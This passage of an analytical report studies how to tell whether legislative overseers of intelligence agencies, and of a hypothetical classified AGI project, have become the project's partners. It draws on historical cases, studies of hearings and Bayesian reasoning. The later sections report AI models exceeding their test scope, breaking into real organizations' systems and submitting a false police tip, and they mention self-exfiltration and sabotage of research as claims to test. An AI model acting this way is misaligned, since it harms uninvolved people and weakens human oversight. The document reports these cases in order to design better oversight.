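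The Senate committee's staff fell from 43 people in 2013 to 36 in 2020, then rose to 42 in 2022, according to *Senate Staff Levels, 1977-2022* (Petersen and Wolanin, 2023). The House committee's staff grew from 24 in 2015 to 42 in 2019, then fell to 35 in 2023, according to *House of Representatives Staff Levels, 1977-2023* (Petersen, 2023).

Small changes in these numbers mean little, because they come from telephone directories that may omit some employees or list people who have left. House Armed Services, for instance, appears to have jumped from 37 staff in 2019 to 63 in 2020, but Petersen switched from printed directories to the online one that year, which may explain much of the increase.

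In 2007, the 34 staff members each covered an average of about $1.9 billion in intelligence spending, a tiny fraction of what each member of the defense appropriators' staff covered. They were therefore much better placed to examine a program closely, but they were still too few to check everything in detail.

Staff numbers are some evidence about neglect, since a committee with very few staff can't examine much. They are almost useless as evidence of capture. Forty staff who came from the CIA and hope to return may be less willing to challenge it than ten without those ties. Former CIA staff may also know where to look for problems, so their background alone doesn't show that a committee is captured.

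It would help to know who chose a committee's staff. Since 2005 the Senate Intelligence Committee has had to hire one staff member chosen by each of its senators, and the vice chairman has controlled at least 40 percent of the money for staff. A skeptical minority member therefore has at least one person on the staff whom the chairman didn't choose. Under the rules, that person has the same access to the committee's information and records as the rest of the staff, as determined by the chairman and vice chairman.

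## Checking the indicators against later revelations and agency behaviour

Staff numbers, turnover, hearings and critical reports are useful indicators only if they are connected to how agencies behave. Researchers can check this by taking misconduct that later became public and examining the indicators from when it was still secret. They can also track whether agencies change their behaviour after a committee questions them.

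### Looking back from a scandal

A fair test of the indicators against past scandals can use only what an outsider could have known before the misconduct came out. Committees tend to get tougher after a scandal, as the peaks in hard questions in 1975 and 1987 suggest, so including later evidence would make the indicators look better than they are. The test also needs quieter periods for comparison, because a low number of hearings before a scandal isn't a warning sign if the committee held just as few at other times.

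Quiet periods are hard to identify because misconduct may have gone undiscovered. Even a complete list of misconduct wouldn't show which committees were captured, because an agency can deceive a determined committee, and an agency may happen to behave well under a captured one.

#### Iran-contra

The last Boland Amendment banned support for the contra rebels' military operations in Nicaragua, but staff of the National Security Council, which advises the president, organized it. In the summer of 1985 the press reported that the staff were raising money for the rebels and helping them militarily. Robert McFarlane, President Reagan's national security adviser, assured congressional committees in person and in writing that his staff were obeying the law. A year later his successor, John Poindexter, repeated the assurance. Oliver North, a council staff member, told the House intelligence committee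 that he neither raised funds for the contras nor gave them military advice.

The denials held until October 1986, when Nicaraguan soldiers shot down one of the operation's planes. The contra operation and the secret arms sales to Iran became public that October and November, according to *Executive Summary, Final Report of the Independent Counsel for Iran/Contra Matters* (Walsh, 1993).

Johnson writes that the affair took place while two dedicated overseers, David Boren and Lee Hamilton, led the intelligence committees. Hamilton did chair the House committee in 1985 and 1986, but David Durenberger, a Minnesota Republican, chaired the Senate committee in those years. Boren took over in 1987, after the operation had become public. The error does little to weaken Johnson's point that active chairmen can be fooled, because he also counts Durenberger as active.

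Hamilton later recalled that he and his colleagues were skeptical of McFarlane and asked him the same question in several ways. McFarlane never wavered. Hamilton told him, "I for one am willing to take you at your word," and the committee dropped its inquiry. Someone coding that meeting would probably have recorded hard questions. Fire-alarm oversight had also worked, since the committee was responding to press reports more than a year before the scandal broke. The committee needed a way to check McFarlane's answer, such as bank records or a witness from outside the White House.

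An outsider judging the committees in the middle of 1986 would have found mixed evidence. The Senate committee had recently lost most of its members and rarely met in public. But the Boland ban on a covert operation that the president badly wanted was strong evidence of adversarial oversight. That evidence was sound, since White House staff lied to the committees largely because they expected objections, and would have had less reason to lie to partners.

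The operation also ran through the White House, so indicators of how well the committees supervised the CIA could easily have missed it. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report of Activities* (1989), which covers 1985 and 1986, came too late to help. Boren put it into the *Congressional Record* three years after the exposure.

#### The wiretapping program

Soon after the September 11 attacks, President Bush authorized the National Security Agency to monitor some international calls and emails without warrants. His administration briefed a few congressional leaders, but most members of the intelligence committees knew nothing about the program until the *New York Times* revealed it in December 2005.

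Johnson published a warning in this case. In May 2003 he called the period since the attacks an "Era of Congressional Acquiescence". He thought oversight had come to mean rallying behind the agencies in the war on terrorism, and he quoted an observer who described the committees and agencies as a "mutual admiration society". Johnson didn't know about the wiretapping, so he wrote without hindsight. But he was critical of the committees in most periods, and a frequent critic will sometimes happen to speak just before a scandal.

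The other indicators were more reassuring, and alone would have suggested that the Senate committee was working well. By the end of 2004 it was holding more closed hearings than before, had unanimously approved its harsh report on Iraq and had voted twice to end an expensive satellite program.

The clearest sign of trouble was a secret handwritten letter to Vice President Dick Cheney in July 2003. In it, John D. Rockefeller IV, the committee's vice chairman, said he could neither fully evaluate nor endorse the program because the secrecy rules kept him from consulting staff or lawyers. He kept a copy and released it only after the *Times* published its story, so anyone judging him by his public record before then would have missed his objection.

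In February 2006 the committee's Republican majority declined to open the investigation Rockefeller wanted. That refusal is better evidence about the committee than anything from before the story broke, because by then every member knew the program existed. It doesn't show whether the majority was protecting the agency or the president.

#### Few open hearings as a warning

The Senate committee held one open hearing in the Congress before the Iran-contra exposure and two in the Congress before the wiretapping story. Milward's counts for the 13 Congresses from 1979 to 2004 allow a rough test of whether a low number is a warning sign.

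In at least five of those Congresses, the executive branch misled the committee or hid a major program from most of its members. The cases are CIA director William Casey's deception of Barry Goldwater in 1984, Iran-contra in 1985 and 1986, the CIA's alleged lies about Guatemala in 1995 and 1996, and the wiretapping program, which counts for two Congresses, 2001–02 and 2003–04. The table shows how well a threshold of three open hearings would have identified these Congresses.

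| | Three or fewer open hearings | Four or more |
|---|---|---|
| The five Congresses with deception or concealment | 1983–84, 1985–86, 2003–04 | 1995–96, 2001–02 |
| The other eight | 1979–80 | Seven Congresses |

The threshold catches three of the five and gives one false alarm, but an indicator unrelated to deception would do at least that well about 12 percent of the time. The true chance is higher, because the threshold was chosen to fit the data. The list of deceptions is probably incomplete, and a single addition could change the result. The Guatemala case is a particularly bad miss because it fell in the Congress in which the committee held the most open hearings.

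### Press coverage and ten shocks

In 2013 Johnson compared the news coverage of ten intelligence scandals and failures since 1947, from the outbreak of the Korean War to the wiretapping program, with the oversight that followed each one. He found that little coverage often went with weak oversight, moderate coverage with moderate oversight, and heavy coverage with energetic oversight.

If he is right, a burst of hearings after a scandal may reflect press coverage more than the committee's own initiative, which would make it weak evidence of independence. An inquiry into something the press had ignored would be strong evidence.

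But ten cases can't establish this, especially when the researcher picks them. Johnson admits that others might choose differently. He included the CIA's suspected part in the Watergate cover-up because people at the time thought it could become a major scandal, though it never became much of one. He left out the CIA's harsh interrogations, but acknowledges that they could be added. Half of his cases come from before the permanent committees existed, when Congress had far weaker tools.

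The direction of cause is uncertain too. Heavy coverage may push legislators to act, but televised hearings also produce heavy coverage. A serious scandal might lead to both, even if the coverage itself has no effect on legislators. To separate these explanations, a researcher could count only the articles that appeared before Congress announced its first inquiry.

A larger gap is that all ten cases became known, so the sample leaves out any misconduct that neither the press nor Congress discovered. The wiretapping case also suggests that heavy coverage isn't always enough to prompt an investigation, since the Senate committee declined to open one two months after a front-page story. Milward found fewer open hearings in crisis years, contrary to Johnson's result, but her data are too unreliable to count for much against his.

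### How long overseers wait for bad news

Notification lag is the time between an incident inside an agency and the day someone tells its overseers. It should be easier to measure than a committee's attitude because it needs only two dates, but a recent complaint about the Director of National Intelligence shows that both can be hard to establish.

In May 2025 an anonymous government insider filed a top-secret complaint alleging that Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, had withheld classified information for political reasons. The complaint reached the "Gang of Eight" congressional leaders on February 2, 2026, according to a letter from Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner, Himes Demand Answers from DNI on Delayed Whistleblower Complaint*, 2026).

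Warner and Himes put the delay at more than nine months. Klepper (2026) puts it at eight months in the Associated Press report *Republicans reject complaint about Gabbard as Democrats question time it took*. The delay was between 247 and 277 days, depending on which day in May the insider filed the complaint.

The Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Tulsi Gabbard’s hypocritical chokehold on whistleblowers* describes rules more complicated than the 21 days Warner says the law allows. An inspector general has a few weeks to decide whether a complaint has merit. If it does, the agency head gets the complaint and must send it to Congress within seven days. If it doesn't, the complainant may still take it to Congress, but needs the director's instructions on how to do so.

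The acting inspector general in 2025 found that the allegation against Gabbard did not appear credible. She couldn't assess a second allegation, that Gabbard's general counsel's office had failed to report a potential crime to the Justice Department, so it is debatable whether the 21-day limit applied. The missing instructions are a clearer failure. On February 24, 2026, Warner and Himes wrote that the complainant still hadn't received them, although the law requires the director to provide them even when the inspector general doesn't find the complaint credible.

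Gabbard's office denied wrongdoing and said the complaint contained so many classified details that it needed a long legal and security review. The new inspector general, Christopher Fox, also blamed the October government shutdown and the change of inspector general, according to the Washington Examiner's *Complaint against Gabbard alleges DNI withheld classified info for ‘political purposes’*. These events can't explain the delay over the summer, because at least four months passed before either of them happened. Fox learned of the complaint on October 17, the day after he took office, and it reached Congress 108 days later.

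#### Where the clock starts and stops

The insider must have filed the complaint after the events it described, so the notification lag would be longer than eight or nine months if measured from those events.

The end date is also debatable. Only four of the eight people who could read the complaint sat on the intelligence committees. They got a heavily redacted copy, which they had to return without taking notes. When they asked for the intelligence report behind the complaint, Gabbard's office refused, citing executive privilege, the president's right to keep some communications confidential. A researcher could reasonably say that the lag had ended for the leaders but not for everyone else. In the wiretapping program, the lag was similarly short for a few leaders but lasted about four years for most members.

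Recording separate lags for the leaders, the full committee and the public would therefore be better. A short lag for the leaders alone can even weaken oversight, because it lets the agency claim that Congress knew even though the leaders couldn't discuss the matter with anyone.

#### What a delay reveals about the overseers

The overseers' reaction is better evidence about them than a long lag, which is mainly evidence about the agency. The two committees' Republican chairmen, Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Rick Crawford, rejected the complaint. Cotton agreed with the finding that it wasn't credible and thought it came from opposition to Gabbard and the administration. Warner accused the administration of trying to bury the complaint.

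Cotton may have been right about the complaint, but whether it arrived on time is a separate question from whether it was true. Even a chairman who thinks this complaint was baseless needs to receive the next one promptly. An overseer who dismissed the allegation and also demanded an explanation for the delay would have been hard to accuse of either capture or partisanship.

The members divided by party, so partisanship explains their reactions at least as well as capture does. Observing how the same chairmen react to a similar delay under a Democratic president would help distinguish the two explanations.

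### Do hearings change what agencies do?

Comparing indicators with later scandals shows only whether the indicators gave a warning. Hearings could also improve how agencies behave. Two large studies have tested this, both mostly on domestic agencies.

#### Improper payments

Ban and Hill (2025), in *Efficacy of Congressional Oversight*, studied improper payments, which are payments that the government shouldn't have made or made in the wrong amount, such as a Medicaid payment to a provider with a revoked license. Agencies estimate the rate of improper payments, as a percentage, by auditing a sample from the previous year. Researchers can compare this rate between agencies and over time, and both parties agree that it should be lower.

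Ban and Hill collected these rates for fiscal years 2000 to 2021, along with the congressional hearings on improper payments and the agencies that sent witnesses. In simplified form, their main model is:

*improper payment rate = agency's usual level + effect of that year + effect of a hearing held that year + γ × years since the agency's last hearing*

The first term accounts for lasting differences between agencies. The Treasury's rate, for example, averages around 20 percent, while that of the government's personnel office is below 1 percent. The second term accounts for anything that affects all agencies in the same year, such as a new law. The coefficient γ is then the average change in the rate for each year after a hearing.

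Ban and Hill estimated γ at about −0.1 percentage points for whole agencies and −0.17 for individual programs. Both estimates are about three times their standard errors, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. The rate seems to go up in the year of the hearing itself, though that estimate is very uncertain. Ban and Hill think this happens because agencies start looking harder for errors and therefore find more.

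These are small changes. The average program's rate rose from 4.0 percent in 2005 to 5.9 percent in 2021, despite two decades of hearings and several new laws. One federal highway program made $697 million in improper payments in 2021. Ban and Hill estimate that a hearing would have reduced that by about $99 million.

The estimated size of the effect depends heavily on the model. When Ban and Hill compared the average rate after a hearing with the rate before it, without assuming steady yearly progress, they found a fall of 1.5 points, about a quarter of the average rate in 2021. But a newer method, which avoids comparing agencies with others that have already had a hearing, gave very imprecise estimates and no sign of a substantial effect. Ban and Hill's conclusion that hearings help a little is a reasonable middle position, but their results are compatible with almost anything from no effect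 to a fairly large one.

Ban and Hill's main model also resets the count of years to zero at every new hearing. Oddly, it therefore predicts no improvement for an agency that Congress calls every year, but continuing improvement for one that Congress calls once and never again. This is less worrying because they report that their result holds up when they account for the total number of hearings an agency has had.

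#### Infractions that come back

Feinstein (2018), in *Congress in the Administrative State*, covered a much wider range of problems. He collected 14,431 agency "infractions" from 1991 to 2012, about 80 percent of them from reports by inspectors general. The rest came from critical editorials in the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*, and from lists of management problems by Congress's audit agency.

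He gave each infraction a code for the agency and one of 42 codes for the subject. If a hearing with the same two codes took place within a year, he counted the infraction as having had a hearing. If another infraction with the same codes appeared in the year after that, he counted it as a recurrence.

One of his examples is the federal agency for highway safety. In January 2002 an inspector general criticized it for failing to set up a system for tracking vehicle defects. A House subcommittee attacked the delay at a hearing the next month, and the agency finished the first phase that year. But an overdue rule on tire pressure warnings, discussed at the same hearing, was still unresolved more than two years later.

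Infractions recurred 33.3 percent of the time after a hearing and 40.9 percent of the time without one. The difference is 7.6 percentage points, so the often-quoted 18.5 percent is a relative reduction, measured against the higher rate.

Feinstein estimates that hearings prevent 47 recurrences a year, but that figure looks too high. His data include 5,202 infractions with hearings over 22 years, or about 236 a year, and 7.6 percent of 236 is 18. He may have applied the 18.5 percent to all infractions with hearings, which would give about 44.

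Feinstein's measure also counts criticism, not misconduct. After a hearing, an inspector general may move on to another subject and a newspaper may lose interest, even if the agency has fixed nothing. He has to assume that attention fades at the same rate whether or not Congress holds a hearing. The codes are also broad, so two unrelated problems at the same agency can count as one recurring problem.

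#### Committees choose their subjects

Both studies have to deal with selection effects, because committees don't choose hearing subjects at random. In an invented example, an agency has 100 easy problems, of which 20 percent come back, and 100 hard ones, of which 60 percent come back. Hearings make no difference to either kind. If a committee holds hearings on 80 of the easy problems and 20 of the hard ones, 28 of those 100 problems will come back, compared with 52 of the 100 without hearings. Hearings would then seem to cut recurrence almost in half.

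The opposite bias is also possible, since a committee that takes on only the worst problems will look ineffective even if its hearings help.

Feinstein tried to solve this by pairing each infraction that had a hearing with a similar one that didn't. Both had to concern the same subject in the same Congress. He also matched them as closely as possible on other characteristics, including press attention and how far the agency, the committee and Congress disagreed politically. The matching removes much of the problem, but he had no direct measure of how hard an infraction was to fix, and he acknowledges that he couldn't account for the interests of donors or legislators' pet causes.

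Ban and Hill face a different version of the problem, because committees might stop calling an agency to hearings once its payments improve. The improvement would then cause the long gap since the last hearing rather than result from it. They checked whether earlier changes in an agency's rate predicted hearings and found that they didn't, which is evidence against this explanation but doesn't rule it out.

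A committee's choice of hearing topics matters even more for detecting capture. A captured committee could hold hearings only on faults that its agency was already fixing, and improvements would then follow most of its hearings. Improper payments are a topic of this kind, since hardly anyone defends them and an agency loses little by reducing them. Improvement after a hearing is better evidence of adversarial oversight if the agency had resisted the change.

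### From open agencies to secret ones

These results may not apply to intelligence agencies, partly because publicity seems to be an important part of how hearings work. A committee staff director told Ban and Hill that "things aren't prioritized without public attention", and another staff member mentioned "publicity, heat, transparency". A closed hearing has almost none of these. Officials may still dread explaining themselves in private, but neither study measured whether private embarrassment works as well.

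The threat behind a hearing is also weaker for the intelligence committees. Feinstein thinks that agencies respond to hearings largely because Congress might otherwise punish them with a new law. He found that committees hold more hearings when their views are close to the full chamber's, and this closeness makes the threat believable. Such threats are harder for the intelligence committees to make because of secrecy and the appropriators' control of the money.

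Hearings seemed to reduce recurrence in six of Feinstein's seven broad subject groups, although the evidence for most of these fell just short of the usual standard. For the seventh, civil rights and civil liberties, the estimate was too uncertain to support any conclusion. Yet many of the worst intelligence scandals, including mail opening and warrantless wiretapping, were violations of civil liberties.

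Secrecy could also make hearings more effective. Intelligence officials answer to few outsiders, so a committee's question may stand out more than it would at a domestic agency that deals with reporters, lawsuits and interest groups every day. Determining which effect is stronger requires measuring how secret agencies behave.

Checking the indicators against agency behaviour is very difficult because intelligence has no equivalent of the improper payment rate. *Intelligence Outcomes* (2015), a study from Virginia Tech, tried to get around this by comparing two long periods: 1947 to 1975, when Congress mostly left the agencies alone, and 1976 to 2004, when the permanent committees were active. For each period, it counted intelligence failures and wars that the United States neither started nor managed to avoid. It analysed the counts with Poisson regression, which is designed for counts of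 events.

The outcomes are well chosen, since preventing surprises is a large part of the agencies' job. But there was only one change from lax to active oversight, and much else changed between the two periods, including the end of the Cold War. Investigators may also have recorded later failures more thoroughly, partly because the new committees asked about them, which would make the agencies' performance appear to decline as oversight improved.

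The study also compiled data on leaks, which are even harder to interpret. A leak can expose an agent or ruin an operation, but most overseers learned of the secret programs that newspapers revealed in 1974 and 2005 only because people told reporters about them.

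## Signs that an AGI project's overseers had become its partners

As of December 2026, no government appears to have announced a classified project to build AGI. That is weak evidence that none exists, because governments sometimes hide their most important weapons programs even from legislators. Very few members of Congress knew about the Manhattan Project until the United States used the atomic bombs it had built.

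The Washington Times (2024) reported that a commission advising Congress on China had recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. For now, the closest American equivalents are a public research program and a secret process for testing private companies' models.

The Energy Department leads the research program, the Genesis Mission, which aims to speed up research with AI, not to build AGI. *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) reports that federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion to the mission across 278 projects. The Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee and the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee normally oversee the department's research, and the appropriators fund it.

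The testing process began with an executive order in June 2026. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that the order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency, two other agencies and White House officials 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking advanced AI. Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) reports that they met the deadline, but that the White House would not disclose what they had produced, who had seen it or when companies would use it.

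The intelligence and armed services committees oversee the National Security Agency, the homeland security committees oversee the government's cybersecurity agency, and the Senate Commerce and House Science committees oversee its standards institute. No committee is clearly responsible for the whole process. The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* calls for a single committee drawn from both houses to deal with the danger of AI systems that automate AI research. Such a committee would have time to learn the subject, but it could end up promoting what it oversees, as the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy did.

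Partnership with AI companies is already official policy in the executive branch. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that President Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight in September 2026. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." At the same event, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). Subtle indicators aren't needed to detect a partnership that the government advertises, but they would be needed for a congressional committee that still described itself as a check on the project.

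Anyone who counts such a committee's hearings by keyword will also have to search for "Super Intelligence". On the day of the accord, Trump made it the government's preferred term for AI in official documents (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). A search for "artificial intelligence" alone could show a drop in oversight when only the vocabulary had changed.

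### Eight signs

Suppose the United States starts a classified AGI project and one congressional committee oversees it. The table lists eight signs that the committee might have become the project's partner, though each has an innocent explanation.

| Sign | What to count | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The project decides what to brief | Share of briefings that the committee requested, compared with those the project offered | The project tells the committee everything before it asks |
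| Few outside witnesses | Share of witnesses with no job, contract or funding from the project | Few qualified outsiders have security clearances |
| The committee accepts refusals | Requests that the project refused or left past their deadline, and what the committee did next | The project offered an adequate substitute |
| No money withheld | Share of the budget that the committee holds back until the project meets a condition | The project already meets the conditions |
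| No adverse findings | Findings, public or secret, that the project failed or misled the committee | The project is doing well |
| No independent tests | Share of the project's main technical claims that outsiders have tested | Outside testing could expose the model to theft |
| Outsiders report incidents first | Share of incidents that the committee first heard of from the press, a whistleblower, a victim or another agency | The project hadn't discovered the incidents itself |
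| People move to the project | Share of departing members and staff who join the project or its contractors within two years | Few other employers need their skills |

#### Requests, refusals and money

Officials who choose the subject of every briefing also choose what the committee won't hear about. A researcher should therefore record who picked the subject of each briefing rather than who formally requested it. For example, if the project offers a tour of its data center and the chairman then formally requests one, the project picked the subject.

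Outside witnesses can be hard to identify. A university researcher may have no contract with the project but still rely on it for computing power or access to its models. A count of outside witnesses should exclude such people, even though very few witnesses may remain.

Refused requests are unusually informative because they show a conflict, and the committee has to decide whether to repeat the demand, issue a subpoena, withhold money or let the matter drop. But the number of refusals is hard to interpret without the number of requests, because a committee may avoid refusals by asking only for things the project is happy to give. Suppose one committee makes 40 requests in a year and the project refuses ten, while another makes ten requests and the project refuses none. If the first committee fought eight of its ten refusals, it has the far better record, even though the second appears to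 have a more cooperative project.

Withholding money is another way a committee can show that it will penalize a project. Congress sometimes provides funds but makes an agency wait for part of them until it has, for example, delivered a report. This doesn't show up in a comparison of the requested, authorized and appropriated budgets, because the total stays the same. The researcher should also check when the money was released, because a committee that releases it before the project has met the condition shows the project that it can ignore the next one.

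#### Findings and tests

An adverse finding, whether public or secret, should be one the project would have preferred the committee not to reach, for example that officials wrongly said a model had no internet access.

To measure independent testing, the committee would first need a list of the project's claims that it relies on. These might include claims that no model can copy itself to a computer outside the building, or that the project's monitors would catch a model sabotaging research. The measure is the share of these claims that outsiders have tested, so three out of 20 would be 15 percent. An outsider is someone the project doesn't employ or pay, and whose access it can't cut off because of a bad result. Outsiders also need access to the current model, since the committee may learn little about this year's model from a test of last year's.

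Such tests are increasingly needed because several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, according to the British government's AI Security Institute in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

A 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute shows what a government tester can find. The institute gave Claude Mythos 5, a model made by the American company Anthropic, a cybersecurity exercise that required it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took actions that went beyond the exercise's intended scope and affected real people and organizations. The institute published its own report on August 4, so the public didn't have to rely on Anthropic's account.

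The case also shows that outside tests can do harm. The testers had given the model internet access, as was their standard practice, and the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally released models were off. An AGI project could use an incident like this as a reason to keep outsiders away. Safer test conditions would be a better remedy, and the institute no longer gives models internet access by default in these tests.

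#### How the overseers hear of incidents

Notification lag for an AGI project is the time the project takes to notice an incident plus the time it then takes to tell its overseers. A small incident at Anthropic shows why the two should be measured separately. On July 18, 2026, its model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One was a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, where the model submitted a false tip claiming to have seen someone who matched a description. Its instructions barred it from logging in, creating accounts and entering personal data, but not from submitting forms.

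| Date | Event | Days since the tip |
|---|---|---|
| July 18 | Claude submits the tip | 0 |
| September 28 | Anthropic discovers it | 72 |
| October 7 | Anthropic tells the police | 81 |
| October 9 | Anthropic publishes a report | 83 |

The police statement in ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) gives the dates of discovery and notification. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. Nearly 90 percent of that delay came before Anthropic knew what had happened. Anthropic would therefore not have violated a rule requiring companies to report incidents within ten days of discovery, although the police waited almost twelve weeks.

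A long delay between an incident and its discovery suggests poor monitoring, while a long delay between discovery and reporting may suggest concealment. If a committee asks only about reporting delays, a project may be able to avoid reporting incidents by not looking for them.

The police hadn't noticed the tip either. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they found it in the site's records, marked as spam, only after Anthropic told them about it. So if outsiders never report an incident to the committee, it may be because they haven't noticed any.

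Outside review can speed up discovery even when the reviewers find nothing themselves. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the scan missed a set of transcripts, which staff identified in August while gathering material for METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI models. The missed set contained a fourth break-in, from January, which had gone unnoticed for at least six months.

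Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. That is reassuring, but Claude itself reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the first stage had flagged. The overseers of an AGI project would have good reason to ask outsiders to recheck a sample.

#### People who move to the project

A count of job moves between the committee and the project should include both directions and be reported as a share of all departures, because three moves out of four departures are more worrying than three out of thirty.

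Overseers leaving to work for a project's contractors may be a weaker sign of capture for an AGI project than for a spy agency. An AGI project's contractors would probably include the largest chip, cloud and AI companies, which employ a large share of the people who understand the technology. An overseer with that expertise might join one of them without having done the project any favors. It would be more telling if the most lenient overseers went to contractors while those who had pressed the project hardest found jobs elsewhere.

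### From a sign to a probability

Bayes' rule is a formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. With invented numbers, suppose an observer begins by thinking there is a 30 percent chance that the committee is captured. Three years then pass without an adverse finding. The observer thinks this is 90 percent likely if the committee is captured and 40 percent likely if it isn't. The new probability of capture is:

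*(0.30 × 0.90) / (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.40) = 0.27 / 0.55 ≈ 0.49*

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 oversight committees, 300 are captured, and 270 of those make no adverse finding. Of the other 700, 280 make none. So of the 550 committees that make no adverse finding, 270, or 49 percent, are captured.

Three years without an adverse finding should therefore leave the observer roughly undecided about whether the committee has been captured. An adverse finding would have been stronger evidence against capture. Of the 450 committees that make one, only 30 are captured, so the probability of capture would have fallen from 30 percent to about 7 percent.

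The committees that aren't captured include neglectful ones as well as adversarial ones. Suppose half of the 700 are adversarial and half neglectful, and that 20 percent of the adversarial ones and 60 percent of the neglectful ones make no finding in three years. These rates average to the overall figure of 40 percent.

| Kind of committee | At the start | After three years without a finding |
|---|---|---|
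| Captured | 30% | 49% |
| Neglectful | 35% | 38% |
| Adversarial | 35% | 13% |

The lack of findings is good evidence that the committee isn't adversarial. It does much less to distinguish capture from neglect.

The result also depends heavily on the 40 percent figure, which is the hardest to estimate because it varies with how well the project is run. Raising it to 70 percent for a very well-run project lowers the probability of capture from 49 to about 36 percent.

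#### Signs with a common cause

Suppose the observer then learns that the committee hasn't withheld any money in the three years either. Taken alone, this is also 90 percent likely for a captured committee and 40 percent likely for one that isn't captured. Applying Bayes' rule again with these numbers raises the probability of capture to 68 percent.

It is a mistake to treat the two signs as independent, because a committee that has found no fault usually has no reason to withhold money. Suppose that, among committees without an adverse finding, 95 percent of the captured ones and 85 percent of the others withhold nothing. About 257 of the 270 captured committees and 238 of the 280 others then remain, so the second sign raises the probability of capture only from 49 to 52 percent.

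A single cause other than capture could explain most of the eight signs. A committee with three overworked staff members will request few briefings, find few outside witnesses, arrange no tests and make no findings, whatever it thinks of the project. An observer who mistakenly treated the signs as independent evidence, each of the same strength, would be 99.6 percent sure of capture.

The observer should therefore ask how much each sign adds once the others are known. Requests, outside witnesses and tests all depend on how much work the committee does. Refusals, withheld money and adverse findings all depend on its willingness to confront the project. Job moves depend less on either, so they may add more than another sign from a group the observer has already counted. Estimating these overlaps well would require records from many committees, and there may only ever be one AGI project to study.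 Treating each group as roughly one piece of evidence is crude, but it is much safer than multiplying all eight signs together as if they were independent.

### Who could see the signs

Most of these signs would be in classified records. The committee and the project would know who requested a briefing and how many requests the project had refused. Outsiders could see some job moves, an occasional public finding and perhaps a budget total.

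The public can't easily use the Bayesian example because a committee that isn't captured may make adverse findings and keep them secret. Suppose a captured committee has a 98 percent chance of going three years without a *public* adverse finding, and a committee that isn't captured has an 80 percent chance. Three years without a public finding would then raise the probability of capture only from 30 to 34 percent.

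Outsiders have already faced this problem with the secret testing process for AI models. Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, reports that the advocacy group Protect Democracy sued federal agencies for information about it. The government responded with 132 pages of records, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, described the process as only "very partly" revealed. Such requests would help even less with an AGI project, because the Freedom of Information Act exempts properly classified records and doesn't apply to Congress's own files.

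The committee could publish numbers without revealing secrets. If it reported that it had requested 31 of 50 briefings and that the project had refused four of the committee's requests, a rival state would learn almost nothing about how to build AGI. The same would be true of the typical notification lag and the share of technical claims that outsiders had tested. But a rival could infer from a sudden jump in incidents that the project was in trouble, so the committee might wait a year before publishing that number.

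More detailed incident reports carry risks. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) does not name the organizations the company's models affected, partly because naming them could expose weaknesses in their systems and partly because they asked not to be named. A classified project would have the same reason to leave out names, but less reason to leave out dates.

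Published counts still depend on whether the people counting are honest. An outside panel with security clearances could read a sample of the committee's files each year and publish a short verdict. The leaders of both parties would have to choose the panel, because a captured committee would probably choose people who agreed with it. The panel could be captured too, but it would have less daily contact with the project and no programs of its own to defend.

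### Meeting the targets without scrutiny

Publishing the signs would create another problem, because people who know how others will judge them tend to improve their score on the measure instead of the quality it is meant to track. Economists call this Goodhart's law.

A committee can meet numerical targets for independence while still acting as the project's partner. Suppose Congress requires it to initiate half of its briefings, draw a third of its witnesses from outside the project, withhold 2 percent of the project's budget, make one adverse finding a year and have outsiders test three technical claims. The project's liaison officer drafts the briefing requests, and the committee sends them back on its own letterhead. The outside witnesses are retired project scientists. The committee withholds the money until the project delivers an organization chart, which takes less than a week. The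 adverse finding concerns late travel receipts. The outside testers confirm three capabilities of the model that nobody had doubted.

The committee has met every target without troubling the project at all.

Notification lag is just as easy to improve. If one serious incident takes 81 days to reach the committee and 99 trivial ones take a day each, the average is 1.8 days. The median is no better, at one day. The committee would have to sort incidents by severity before calculating anything, and people would then disagree about who decides what counts as severe.

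A better defense is to read a random sample of the work behind the numbers. For each briefing request, finding or test, the reader asks whether an honest result could have hurt the project. The organization chart and the travel receipts would both fail this standard. Applying it requires judgment, so two people should review the sample separately. Congress could publish the standard but keep secret which items they will examine.

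Gaming the targets can itself be evidence of partnership. A neglectful committee might let the project draft its requests simply to save work. But if the committee knew that the targets were meant to test its independence and got the project's help in meeting them, that would be perhaps the clearest sign of partnership. Someone inside would probably have to reveal it.

### Should overseers be partners in a race?

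All of this assumes that partnership is bad. Some people would say that in a race with a rival state it is exactly what the country needs. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. The first state to build AGI may gain a lasting advantage over the others.
2. A rival is close behind, and its own legislature won't slow it down.
3. Hard questions, withheld money and outside tests take time, and any faults that leak out will help the rival.
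4. Overseers therefore serve the public best by helping the project to win.

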